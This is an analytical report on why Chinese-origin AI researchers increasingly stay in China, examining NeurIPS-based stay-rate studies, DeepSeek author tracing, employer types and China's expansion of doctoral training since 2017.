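# Why Chinese AI graduates increasingly stay in China, and what follows from their work for large technology platforms

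## How a Chinese student becomes an AI researcher

More of the world's leading AI researchers earn their undergraduate degrees in China than in any other country. Nearly half the authors in a 2022 sample from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), perhaps the top conference in the field, took their first degree there (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*). For a long time, many of the strongest students left for graduate school, most often in the United States, and around nine in ten of those who went there for a doctorate stayed. More of them now study and work in China. Chinese technology companies such as ByteDance, which developed TikTok, Alibaba and Tencent compete to hire them, often before they graduate.

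Where these researchers end up working affects which country builds the most capable AI systems. It also affects their own freedom, since companies, government institutes and universities differ in how much they let staff choose research questions or publish awkward results.

### From the entrance examination to the laboratory

The usual route begins with the gaokao, the national university entrance examination. About 12.9 million students registered for it in 2026, according to Xinhua's *12.9 mln Chinese students to participate in annual college entrance exam* (2026). The admission rate for four-year degrees was 36.51 per cent in 2024 (Caixin Global, 2026). The universities that supply the best AI laboratories are far harder to enter. In Zhejiang province, the combined admission rate of Peking and Tsinghua universities was 0.16 per cent in 2022, according to *The Myth of China's "AI Talent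 Pipeline"*, Qian's essay on growing up in this system in Hangzhou.

Students can bypass the gaokao by winning an international olympiad in mathematics, informatics or one of a few other subjects, which guarantees a place at Peking or Tsinghua. The odds are also poor on this route. At Qian's high school, the top one in the city, at least 400 students entered olympiad training, fewer than 30 could expect to reach the national stage, and fewer than five made a national team. Students eliminated late had missed months of gaokao preparation. Qian thinks the whole system wastes most of the talent that enters it and produces outstanding people mainly because so many students start.

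A student who gets through spends four years on a bachelor's degree, typically in computer science, electronics, mathematics or, increasingly, AI itself. Leaving China first becomes a normal step near the end of the degree. In 2022, 65.6 per cent of Tsinghua University's 3,197 bachelor's graduates, across all subjects, went on to further study in China, 14.0 per cent left to study elsewhere and 17.3 per cent took jobs, according to its graduate employment report, *清华大学2022年毕业生就业质量报告*. Two years later the share of undergraduates leaving to study was 18.4 per cent, according to Global Times' *Over 60% of Tsinghua graduates who studied abroad have returned China* (2025). Pandemic travel restrictions probably held the 2022 figure down, so the rise is weak evidence that students' preferences have changed.

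Graduate school is the most important point of exit, because people tend to stay in the country where they attend it. MIT Technology Review (2024) reported that 90 per cent of AI researchers with graduate training in China had stayed there, as had 80 per cent of those with graduate training in the United States. Some of this is selection, since a student who already hopes to work in California will apply to American universities. But a doctorate also brings a supervisor, collaborators and job offers, most of them local.

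### Papers, internships and the first job

Graduate students work in a professor's laboratory while completing a master's degree, which takes two or three years, or a doctorate, which takes four or more. Publication is the main measure of progress. Qian writes that a doctorate in a computing subject at Zhejiang University requires at least two indexed journal articles as first author, one of them in a journal ranked in roughly the top 15 per cent of its discipline. Recruiters also read the papers. Liu Zhiyuan, a professor in Tsinghua's natural language processing laboratory, told China Newsweek (*等不及毕业了！年薪600万抢人*, 2026) that companies contact some of his students as soon as a paper is out. One company's recruiter suggested that students abandon their degrees and start work at once, which Liu opposed.

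The same article follows Zhou Tianming, a doctoral student in a joint programme between a Chinese university and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Zhou wrote a paper on generating video, and a Tencent research team noticed it and invited him to a dinner during a conference in January 2026. Some months later he applied for an internship under Qingyun, one of the special schemes companies use to recruit selected students. One of his interviewers was the person who had discussed the paper with him at the dinner.

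Internships of this kind are effectively research jobs. Zhou wrote four of his six papers during them, and at one company he could use more than a hundred H20 chips, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. He also had more freedom than the permanent staff, who faced performance reviews and avoided projects likely to fail. He estimates that a company can employ five interns for about the cost of one regular employee and explore five technical approaches at once.

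Students without such an introduction apply early through the ordinary process. People's Daily Online's *AI人材争奪戦 大手テック企業が採用で重視することは？* (2026) describes a Tsinghua master's graduate who began sending out CVs in early August 2025, the summer before graduating, and went through many interviews.

Students have a second opportunity to leave China after the doctorate, when they may take a postdoctoral post or a company job abroad. Official figures don't show clearly how many do. Tsinghua University records 98.6 per cent of its 2022 doctoral graduates as employed, but it counts postdocs abroad as "flexible employment", together with several kinds of work inside China. That category covers 239 of the 2,149 graduates.

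Students who leave at either point sometimes return. Yang Zhilin earned his bachelor's degree at Tsinghua in 2015 and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, then returned to China and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. It is now one of China's best-known model developers.

### Four kinds of employer

Large platforms are technology companies with a big consumer or cloud business that also build AI models. ByteDance is the example that comes up most often. Zhang Chi, who worked in its model-building division, Seed, from 2025 to 2026, described the job in Into Asia's podcast interview *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*. His team trained a model to write machine-checkable mathematical proofs, aiming for a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it reached silver. After that, he said, the team took on more responsibility for the company's main models and the work became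 less like research. A platform can offer a beginner high pay, many chips and a product with a huge audience, but Zhang said the fastest chips went to the teams responsible for pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data) and post-training (the later stages that shape its behaviour).

Model start-ups are younger companies whose main work is building AI models. One is DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described its core staff as new graduates, doctoral students on internships and people a few years out of university. Start-ups mostly offer recruits focus. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, compared adverts from two platforms and four start-ups. They found that DeepSeek and Moonshot recruited narrowly for language models and the products built on them, while ByteDance and Alibaba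 were also hiring for robotics and wearable devices. Start-ups can rent computing power from the platforms' cloud businesses, which makes them customers of the companies they compete with for staff. Several start-ups, however, are now building their own data centres.

State-backed laboratories, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, get most of their money from central or local government. They offer full-time research posts with no consumer product to ship, though researchers may not be free to choose their subject. Before joining ByteDance, Zhang worked at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, led by his former doctoral supervisor, Zhu Songchun. Its six divisions, from computer vision to robotics, were trying to turn Zhu's theory of intelligence into working systems.

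Universities come closest to letting researchers set their own agenda. Tsinghua University's *WE ARE HIRING*, a recruitment notice for the College of AI it opened in 2024, promises new faculty an independent research programme, students, start-up funds and computing support. But many Chinese universities now give junior academics about six years to earn a permanent post or leave, and Qian reports that meeting the stated criteria is often not enough. Zhang still left ByteDance for an assistant professorship at Peking University because he wanted to do more research.

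Chinese AI companies are unusually open to people starting their careers. Wu and colleagues found that technical posts at Chinese AI companies required 1.6 years of experience on average, against 5.5 at American ones. Part of that gap comes from counting adverts that state no requirement as zero years; among adverts that state a number, the Chinese average is 3.4 years. Campus posts make up nearly 20 per cent of the engineering openings the researchers collected. So a change in the career choices of a single year's graduates can quickly affect Chinese AI companies.

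### Why a few thousand people matter

Most AI jobs have little to do with building frontier models, the general-purpose systems that are close to the best in the world when released. AI-related posts make up more than 80 per cent of Alibaba's openings for 2027 graduates and more than 90 per cent of Baidu's (Global Times, *Chinese tech giants widen AI talent hunt as industry shifts*, 2026), but the label is broad. In a survey of employers and individuals by the recruitment site 51job, 53.9 per cent of openings were for application developers, who build products on top of AI models (Du, *AI talent demand surges as top algorithm roles earn 27,000 yuan*, 2026). One recruiter estimates that only about a dozen companies in China can sustain heavy spending on pre-training (ChinaTechNews, *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves*, 2026).

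The people who can do that work are scarce, as their pay roughly indicates. The top starting salary in the 51job survey comes to 324,000 yuan a year, about $48,000. Liu told China Newsweek that doctoral graduates from his group who work on large models can get more than 6 million yuan, over eighteen times as much.

Their decisions also matter a lot because each large training run uses so many chips for so long. Zhang guessed that ByteDance could complete a full round of pre-training and post-training only about once every six months. If that is right, a small group makes a few choices a year about data, design and method, and everyone who builds on the model has to work with them.

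How small the wider research group is depends on how it is defined. China AI Atlas, a database of Chinese-affiliated researchers who publish at the three main machine learning conferences, lists 1,480 people who appear to have finished doctorates in 2025. A few thousand is a reasonable rough estimate of the number of new researchers over several recent years. Some analysts think a country gains more from a large workforce of ordinary engineers than from an elite. MacroPolo, the think tank behind the best-known study of these researchers, takes no side in that dispute in its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. It studies the top tier because it assumes those people are the most likely to produce breakthroughs.

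### Counting who stays

People who study this subject rarely know a researcher's nationality. MacroPolo's staff took a random sample of NeurIPS papers and used LinkedIn profiles and personal websites to find where each author earned a first degree, went to graduate school and was working. They counted anyone whose first degree was from a university in China as a Chinese-origin researcher. This proxy is rough because, as Qian points out, it leaves out the many people who grew up in China and went abroad as undergraduates.

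The stay rate is the share of Chinese-origin researchers in a sample who were studying or working in China when the sample was taken. In 2019 it was 37 per cent among the Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors whom Sheehan and Zhuang describe, and another 56 per cent were at American institutions. The return rate is the share of Chinese-origin researchers with a graduate degree from abroad who now work in China.

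The stay rate, meaning the share of all Chinese-origin researchers who are in China, can rise even if the return rate doesn't change. In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, 60 went to graduate school in China and 40 went abroad. If 90 per cent of those trained in China stay and 20 per cent of those trained abroad return, 62 of the 100 are in China. If 80 had trained in China and 20 abroad, with the same percentages staying and returning, the stay rate would be 76 per cent.

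American writers often use "stay rate" in the opposite sense, to mean the share of foreign graduates who remain in the United States. Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* uses it this way and reports that the rate for Chinese nationals with American science and engineering doctorates fell from more than 90 per cent to roughly 83. A lower rate means that a larger share of these graduates leave for China or a third country.

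MacroPolo counts Hong Kong as part of China, while Chinese universities usually group it with foreign destinations, so a graduate who moves there from the mainland can count as staying in one source and leaving in another.

Any of these rates can describe a stock or a flow. The stock is everyone in the field at a given moment; the flow is the people who enter or move in a given year, such as this year's graduates. Tsinghua's figures for 2024 show how far apart the two can be. In that year's flow, 18.4 per cent of new bachelor's graduates left for further study, yet 91.7 per cent of the university's verified alumni, a stock, were in China. Both can be true, because many of those who leave come back later. (The alumni figure probably runs high as well, since it covers only people who verified themselves through a Chinese messaging app.)

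The 2025 doctoral cohort in China AI Atlas is nine times the size of the 2015 cohort, which had 164 people. Many of those now abroad are therefore young, in a postdoctoral post or a first job, and have not yet had to decide whether to return. So a low return rate today could mean that they are settling abroad, or only that they haven't decided yet.

### Staying in China and joining a platform

People often conflate the claim that graduates stay in China with the claim that they go to work for the large platforms. A doctoral graduate who becomes a lecturer in Wuhan supports only the first claim, while one who joins Tencent's office in the United States supports only the second. MacroPolo's method allows for the Tencent case by recording the country of the workplace separately from the country of the employer's headquarters.

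First jobs from one laboratory show the gap. Tsinghua University's PACMAN group, which works on computer systems, lists eight people who finished doctorates in 2024 and 2025. Seven went to Chinese companies and one to a postdoctoral post at Berkeley. Of the seven, three joined ByteDance and one joined Huawei, which may or may not count as a platform. The other three went to DeepSeek and a smaller company, QingCheng.AI. In Liu's laboratory, four of the 14 graduates of 2026 joined ByteDance, and six stayed in research at universities or institutes. Both are elite groups at one university and are too small to generalise from.

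To measure how many graduates stay in China, we only need to know which country each researcher is in, and the conference samples record that by a published method. To assess what their work means for platforms, we need to know who employed a broad group of graduates over several years, and no comparable sample exists. The available evidence comes mostly from laboratory lists, recruiters' estimates and job adverts, and an advert shows that a company wants people but not that it hired or kept them. Zhang, for example, would have counted as a platform researcher in 2025 and as an academic a year later, but as a Chinese-origin researcher working in China in both years.

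## How many stay in China, and how this is measured

In 2019 a little over a third of the Chinese-origin researchers in the NeurIPS sample were studying or working in China. The share reached 57 per cent in 2022 and 69 per cent in 2025. Any claim that Chinese AI graduates increasingly stay rests mostly on these figures, which come from successive editions of one study. Of two smaller projects, one followed 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found most of them still there. The other examined the people who wrote DeepSeek's papers and found that over half had no recorded affiliation outside China. These results are consistent with one another, though showing this takes some arithmetic.

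### One conference, three editions

MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, first studied the 2018 NeurIPS conference and estimated that Chinese-born researchers did only about 9 per cent of the most elite work (MacroPolo 2019). The series in use today starts with *America's Got AI Talent* (MacroPolo 2020), which covers 175 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS 2019 and their 675 authors. China was the largest source of these researchers, but only 34 per cent of those from China were working there, while about 56 per cent were in the United States. Of the Chinese-origin researchers who had finished graduate school in the United States, 88 per cent had stayed to work there and 10 per cent had gone back to China.

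MacroPolo's second edition, *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), covered 186 papers and 867 authors from NeurIPS 2022. It reported that the Chinese-origin share of authors had risen from 29 to 47 per cent, and that more of these researchers were working in Chinese industry. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that it gave no figure for how many stayed in China. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, took over the series. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, covers more than 10,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025 and also gives the share who stayed in China for 2022.

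| | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2022 | NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
| Authors traced | 675 | 867 | over 10,000 |
| Chinese-origin share of authors | 29% | 46–47% | 57% |
| Stay rate | 34–37% | 57% | 69% |
| Share of all authors in China | 11% | 27–28% | 41% |
| Share of all authors in the United States | 59% | 42–46% | 34% |

More of these researchers now work in China than in the United States. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the more exact figures of 40.6 per cent for China and 34.2 per cent for the United States. China's stay rate also no longer looks unusual. The Carnegie Endowment puts the equivalent rate at 89 per cent for the United States, 77 per cent for South Korea and 60 per cent for Europe.

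Researchers elsewhere had also become less mobile by 2022. MacroPolo found that 42 per cent of all authors were working outside their country of origin, down 13 percentage points from 2019. Among researchers not of Chinese origin, the share working abroad fell from about half to about two-fifths. The share of Indian researchers who stayed in India rose from almost none to a fifth. Any explanation specific to China has to allow for this wider change.

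The 2019 stay rate is given as 37 per cent, 34 per cent or "a third", although all three figures describe the same 675 people. MacroPolo's 34 per cent is the share who were physically in China, while Sheehan and Zhuang's 37 per cent is the share at Chinese institutions. Staff in a Chinese company's American office count only towards the 37 per cent, and staff in an American company's Beijing laboratory only towards the 34 per cent, which probably explains the difference.

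The figures for 2022 also differ slightly. Sheehan and Zhuang place 42 per cent of that year's authors at American institutions, while the Carnegie Endowment reports 46 per cent working in the United States. A change of three or four points between editions is therefore too small to interpret, but the stay rate rose by 20 points in the first three years and by 12 in the next three.

Random error is another reason to ignore small changes. MacroPolo gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points for its 2019 and 2022 estimates for all authors, and a larger one for subgroups. Fewer than 200 authors in the 2019 sample were of Chinese origin, so the true stay rate that year could easily have been anywhere from 30 to 45 per cent.

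The 2025 sample is so large that random error hardly matters, but the collection method changed. MacroPolo's staff had searched for each author by hand. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, explains that the new edition uses career histories that researchers enter themselves on OpenReview, the platform through which NeurIPS receives papers. AI coding tools helped to process the data, and people checked the results. The study covers only authors with a full history from first degree to current employer, about 40 per cent of the 25,677, and they may differ from the rest. For example, the study would overstate the stay rate if students at Chinese universities fill in their first degree more reliably than Chinese-origin staff at American companies do. It would understate the rate if those staff fill it in more reliably.

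### More researchers, and more of them staying

China's share of NeurIPS authors depends mainly on how many authors took their first degree there and how many of those people are there now. Multiplying the two gives Chinese-origin researchers in China as a share of everyone in the sample:

- 2019: 29% × 37% ≈ 11%
- 2022: 47% × 57% ≈ 27%
- 2025: 57% × 69% ≈ 39%

These products are within two percentage points of the shares the studies counted directly. The small gap in 2025 comes from rounding and from people who took their first degree elsewhere and now work in China.

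The Chinese-origin share of authors multiplied by the stay rate grew about 3.7-fold between 2019 and 2025. The share grew 1.97-fold and the stay rate 1.86-fold, so each accounts for roughly half of the increase. Starting from a stay rate of 34 per cent instead of 37 makes its growth 2.03-fold, which hardly changes the split. If the stay rate had remained at 37 per cent, the growth in the Chinese-origin share alone would have given China 21 per cent of authors in 2025. If that share had remained at 29 per cent, the rise in the stay rate alone would have given China 20 per cent.

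China's lead depends on both a larger supply of researchers and a higher stay rate. If either had remained at its 2022 level while the other rose, China would have had about 32 per cent of authors in 2025, and the United States would probably still be ahead. News coverage tends to leave out supply; The Information, for example, attributes the lead to researchers increasingly choosing to stay and work at home. A larger supply is not evidence that any individual graduate has become more willing to stay.

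Most of the growth in China's share of authors came between 2019 and 2022, when the share rose about two and a half times. It then rose by about half over the next three years.

A similar calculation gives a rough estimate of Chinese-origin researchers in America as a share of all authors. In 2019 they made up 27 per cent of researchers at American institutions, which had 59 per cent of the sample, so they were about 16 per cent of all authors. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that by 2022 they were 38 per cent of researchers at American institutions, which works out at 16 to 18 per cent of all authors. The Carnegie Endowment reports a further rise of four points by 2025, to about 42 per cent of a smaller American total, or 14 per cent of all authors.

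Chinese-origin researchers in America have made up a fairly steady share of the researchers at a conference that now accepts four times as many papers, so their number must have grown considerably. In 2019 they outnumbered Chinese-origin researchers in China by about three to two. By 2025 the group in China had grown to almost three times the size of the group in America.

In the 2025 edition, the Carnegie Endowment reports a net loss of 1,729 researchers for China in 2025 and a net gain of 2,145 for the United States. Each figure matches the difference between the number of people in the sample who earned their first degree in that country and the number who now work there. The figures therefore appear to reflect moves made over decades, not just during 2025. China could show a net loss even in a year when hardly anyone left.

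### The researchers who were already in America

Sheehan worked on the original MacroPolo study. In 2025 he and Zhuang went back to its data and traced the 100 Chinese-origin researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019. They found that 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

Because the group numbered only 100, the true share that had moved to China could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 per cent. Even 18 per cent over six years would be far from a mass return.

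Many of the 87 had changed jobs without changing country. By 2025, 41 worked for American companies, 40 were professors at American universities and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. The ten who went to China were unusually prominent. Two founded start-ups, one of them Moonshot AI, two took leadership roles at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. The prominence of those who return may make returning to China seem more common than it is.

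The follow-up also shows that people moving back can explain only part of the higher stay rate. Of every 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2019 sample, 37 were at Chinese institutions, 56 at American ones and seven elsewhere. If a tenth of the 56 had since moved to China and nobody had left, the group's stay rate would now be about 43 per cent. If all seven in other countries had moved to China too, it would be 50 per cent. The rate in the 2025 sample is 69 per cent, so most of the increase must come from people in China who have joined the field since 2019.

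Chinese-origin researchers working in China may have trained there, or trained abroad and returned soon afterwards. The MIT Technology Review figures cited earlier allow a rough estimate of which is more common. If 90 per cent of those who attend graduate school in China stay, and 10 per cent of those who attend it abroad return, then the stay rate of 37 per cent in 2019 implies that about a third of Chinese-origin researchers had gone to graduate school in China, and the rate of 69 per cent in 2025 that nearly three-quarters had.

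If the return rate had tripled to 30 per cent, the share trained in China would still have had to reach about 65 per cent. If the share trained in China hadn't changed, the return rate would have had to reach almost 60 per cent, and nothing in the follow-up of the 100 researchers suggests a rate that high.

MacroPolo calculated in 2020 that if all the top-tier Chinese AI students in the United States had to go home, the number of top-tier AI students in China would more than triple. The United States must therefore have had at least twice as many top-tier Chinese AI students as China had top-tier AI students of any origin.

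The evidence is weakest for recent graduates of American universities. Everyone in the follow-up had published at NeurIPS from an American institution by 2019, and many now have permanent posts. A Chinese student who finished a doctorate in California in 2025 might behave differently. NSDPI's *Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain* (2024), from a national security institute at the University of Virginia, used a separate method based on researchers' training, publications and affiliations. It found that fewer top AI researchers were staying in the United States after training there, and that the number trained in China had risen sharply. The first finding covers researchers of every origin, but Stanford SCCEI reported a decline in stay rates specifically for Chinese science and engineering doctorates. Together, these findings are a reason to think that the 87 per cent figure is too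 high for people graduating now.

### Where DeepSeek's authors trained

DeepSeek lists large numbers of contributors on its papers, so outsiders can trace most of the people behind its models. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) searched for the 223 people named on its first five papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications. They found institutional affiliations for 201. Of these, 111 (55 per cent) had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions, and 49 (24 per cent) had been affiliated with an American one at some point. Thirty-one of the 49 had spent a single year in the United States, and nine had spent five years or more, which is about as long as an American doctorate takes.

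In an update from the Hoover Institution (2026), the same two researchers added the papers on the V3.2 and V4 models, bringing the total to 356 people. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 per cent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Another 80 (30 per cent) had held an American affiliation. The share with only Chinese experience fell slightly over the year, and the share with some American experience rose.

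These studies can't measure a stay rate, because DeepSeek is a Chinese company and nearly everyone who works for it is in China whatever the national trend. They do show that more than half of the DeepSeek staff they cover had trained and built their careers entirely in China. This fits the estimate that most Chinese-origin researchers now go to graduate school in China. It also means a company can build models close to the frontier with a staff mostly of such people.

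The Hoover Institution concludes that American institutions train researchers who then leave, noting that most of the 13 DeepSeek authors who had spent at least five years in the United States had returned to China. But a sample of people who have worked for a Chinese company will contain many returnees and very few who stayed in America. To measure how common returning is, one has to start with people in America and follow them over time, as Sheehan and Zhuang did. The finding that 87 of 100 researchers stayed is compatible with most of DeepSeek's American-trained authors having returned.

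Even the 53.5 per cent figure is uncertain, because no affiliations are known for 85 of the 356 authors. If all of them had worked only in China, the share would be 65 per cent, and if none had, it would be 41 per cent. The higher end is more likely, because Zegart and Johnston found that ten authors without affiliations in the first study had very few publications and were probably junior. Some people in the pool also aren't researchers in the usual sense, since DeepSeek's contributor lists include data annotators and business and compliance staff.

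OpenAlex may also merge people who share a name. The American institutions that Zegart and Johnston list for DeepSeek's authors include Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer, a cancer centre and a fuel-cell manufacturer, all unlikely employers for people who build language models. Many Chinese names look identical in the Latin alphabet, and some of these profiles probably combine two or more people. Such errors add false foreign affiliations, so they would make the group with only Chinese experience look too small. They would also inflate the citation counts of the group with American experience, which the Hoover Institution describes as the most accomplished in the pool. OpenAlex can also make the group with only Chinese experience look too large, because it tracks careers only through publications and so misses degrees taken abroad by people who published nothing there.

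The people at the centre of DeepSeek's work appear to have more foreign experience than the rest. The Hoover Institution classifies ten of the 31 people named on all seven papers as having purely Chinese careers. Mistaken identities might explain some of the difference, since a wrong match is more likely for people with longer publication records.

### What a conference sample can miss

MacroPolo's method, which the Carnegie edition follows, includes graduate students. A doctoral student at Tsinghua therefore counts as staying in China even if she takes a postdoctoral post at Stanford the following year, while a Chinese student at Stanford counts as having left even if he has already accepted a job in Beijing. These errors would cancel out if the two groups were the same size. But as more students train in China, a growing share of those counted as staying haven't yet had to decide where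 to work. The 69 per cent is best read as a measure of where people are now, and a good share of them may still move.

The measured stay rate also depends on who publishes. Chinese doctoral students and junior academics have to publish, while some leading American companies publish much less of their research than they once did. Someone who leaves an American university to build models at one of those companies may stop appearing in NeurIPS papers while still living in the United States. If many Chinese-origin researchers in America have done that, the measured rate will have risen even if nobody changed their mind about where to live.

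This effect could raise the stay rate from 57 to 69 per cent by itself only if it removed about 40 per cent of the Chinese-origin authors outside China from the sample and none of those in China. To produce the whole increase since 2019, it would have to remove almost three-quarters of those outside China, which is very hard to believe because Chinese-origin researchers in America have kept a roughly steady share of all authors. But a smaller effect could plausibly account for several percentage points of the rise since 2022. Chinese rules that reward publication affect the level of the stay rate more than its trend, unless they have become stricter or students have come to prefer NeurIPS to other places to publish.

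The follow-up of the 100 researchers doesn't have this problem, because Sheehan and Zhuang looked for named people whether or not they were still publishing. Nobody appears to have done the same for Chinese-origin researchers who were in China in 2019, so the number who later left is largely a guess.

Nor would the stay rate fall if more students left China for their first degree, because the proxy for origin leaves them out.

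The averages are also a poor guide to the very best researchers. MacroPolo treats everyone accepted at NeurIPS as roughly the top 20 per cent of the field, and uses researchers whose papers were chosen for oral presentation as a proxy for the top 2 per cent. For 2022 it collected data on all 955 researchers in this second group, which eliminated sampling error. According to MacroPolo, the United States was still by far the leading destination for them. The 69 per cent figure would not show whether a country was keeping most of its good researchers but losing many of its best.

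Rankings of individual institutions are less reliable than the national figures. The Carnegie Endowment ranks Peking University first for 2025, a position Google held in 2022. AI World's count of authors at the same conference, cited by KrASIA, ranks Tsinghua first, Google second and Peking third.

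## The case that China now trains at home the researchers it once sent abroad

If nearly three-quarters of Chinese-origin researchers now go to graduate school in China, as the rough estimate above suggests, that could explain most of the rise in the stay rate. Researchers mostly work in the country where they took their graduate degree. China once had too few good doctoral places, so many of its strongest students went to the United States and stayed there. The government and the universities then created more places and recruited better professors. More students now take graduate degrees at home, and they stay for the same reasons earlier graduates stayed in the United States. This explanation does not require researchers to have become keener on living in China, or more than a few to have moved back.

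### How closely work follows the graduate degree

The main evidence comes from MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China's AI talent pool* (2024), cited earlier, which gives retention rates of 90 per cent for graduate schools in China and 80 per cent for those in the United States.

The 90 per cent figure is probably too high, because MacroPolo, which collected the data, counts current students along with people who have finished. According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, which draws on an analysis by The Economist, nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education. If 45 of every 100 people with Chinese graduate training are current students in China, then 45 of the other 55, or 82 per cent, must also be there to reach a total of 90. Similarly, 79 per cent of the people with Chinese doctorates in China AI Atlas's database are now in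 China.

Even 79 per cent is far above the 10 per cent of Chinese-origin researchers with American graduate degrees who had returned to China by 2019, and this gap is the strongest evidence for the explanation.

In a brief for the Quincy Institute, an American foreign policy think tank, Simon (2026) describes how American universities attracted strong foreign students, drew them into American research networks and kept many of them through their most productive years. Simon calls this a "capture effect". Chinese universities should find it easier to keep students who already live in the country and speak the language.

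However, the share of US-trained scientists working abroad grows in the years after they graduate. In *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked people who had earned science and engineering doctorates at American universities since 1980, using the affiliations on their later papers to see where they worked. About 10 per cent were publishing from another country after five years and 25 per cent after fifteen. Among those with AI-related dissertations, the fifteen-year figure was between 20 and 30 per cent.

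These rates include American citizens, who leave less often. The fifteen-year rate is about half the foreign share of graduates, so if nearly all the leavers were foreign, about half of the foreign graduates left within fifteen years. That is probably an overestimate, because the data only cover people who kept publishing and miss those who joined American companies and stopped writing papers. Only about a fifth of recent leavers went to China. But people seem much more likely to still be in the country where they earned their doctorate after five years than after fifteen, and most of China's home-trained AI researchers finished recently. Some of those now in China may leave in their thirties. People who studied abroad are also slow to return, and China AI Atlas puts the typical delay at seven to ten years.

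Researchers who train and start work in China can still leave, as Kaiming He did. He took his first degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate in Hong Kong, which MacroPolo counts as part of China. He then joined Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, where he co-wrote the paper on residual networks, a design that makes very deep neural networks trainable. The paper is the most cited of this century by Nature's count. He is now a tenured professor at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind, according to Phoenix's Chinese summary of a Washington Post article by Damien Ma, co-author of the 2026 Carnegie study.

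### The expansion since 2017

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its national AI plan in July 2017, aiming to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The council told universities to create AI majors and AI schools, and to admit more master's and doctoral students in the field.

In March 2019 the Ministry of Education approved the first bachelor's degrees in AI, at 35 universities. Five years later Ruihan Huang, who worked on MacroPolo's second edition, told MIT Technology Review that there were some 2,000 AI majors. China has only about 1,300 universities that award bachelor's degrees, so this total must include related subjects or several programmes at the same university.

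The new bachelor's degrees came too late to explain most of the change. Students who enrolled in autumn 2019 graduated in 2023, but the stay rate had already risen from 37 to 57 per cent by the 2022 conference. Most people who entered the field in those years had first degrees in computer science, electronics or mathematics.

The AI programmes that Chinese universities opened after the national plan can't have produced the graduates behind the 2018 jump in NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees. MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem*, from 2019, cites a MacroPolo analysis in which the number of these authors grew from around 100 in 2009 to nearly 1,000 in 2018, with the largest jump between 2017 and 2018. The article attributes that jump mainly to second-tier universities that had rushed to open AI programmes after the plan. But a student who entered one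 of those programmes in autumn 2017 would have been starting the second year when the 2018 conference chose its papers. The programmes may still have brought in staff and money.

The growth in graduate places fits the dates better, because doctoral students count towards the stay rate as soon as they publish at NeurIPS. According to the education ministry, Chinese institutions admitted about 84,000 doctoral students across all subjects in 2017 and about 153,000 in 2023. It is unclear how many of the extra places were in AI, but the field grew faster than most. In China AI Atlas, the number of people with Chinese doctorates rises from double figures in the early cohorts to 596 in the 2025 cohort. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that China was producing more bachelor's and doctoral graduates in AI-relevant subjects than the United States, and that its numbers were growing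 faster.

Most of China's largest AI research groups are at institutions that train doctoral students. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that China's AI research workforce grew from under 10,000 in 2015 to 52,000 in 2024. The Chinese Academy of Sciences had 3,453 of these researchers, Tsinghua 2,667 and Peking University 2,123.

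Selective undergraduate classes predate the national plan, and their history supports its emphasis on graduate school, because an excellent first degree made it easier to leave China while the best doctorates were abroad. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, founded Tsinghua's Yao Class in 2005 after leaving Princeton. The class gave a small group of students, many of them olympiad medallists, unusually demanding training in theoretical computer science. Two of its early graduates, Danqi Chen and Tengyu Ma, went on to American doctorates and are now professors at Princeton and Stanford.

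### Bringing back the professors

Doctoral students need good supervisors, and the Chinese government tried to recruit such supervisors from abroad. It launched the Thousand Talents Plan in 2008 and later added a branch for younger scientists. After American authorities began investigating researchers linked to the plan, China moved much of this recruitment to a less public scheme called Qiming.

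According to 虎嗅网's *全世界的年轻人，想去哪里做研究？* (2026), scientists returned under the young scientists' branch because they could have their own laboratory, team and funding earlier than they could abroad. That is a strong offer to a thirty-year-old postdoc, who may otherwise spend years on someone else's projects.

These schemes may have done much to build China's training system even though few people return, because some returnees train others. Five of the ten researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang traced back to China became professors there. Liu Zhiyuan's laboratory at Tsinghua had 14 graduates in 2026 alone, so one returning professor with a group of that size could soon train more researchers than those ten. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement in doctoral training came from returnees and how much from professors who never left.

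China has had much less success recruiting foreign researchers. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes a new visa for scientists and generous research grants, but in 2025 there were about 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States for every American one in China. The Carnegie Endowment puts the 2022 ratio at 46 to one. The growth in China's research workforce has come almost entirely from its own students.

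### Where the authors of 2025 studied

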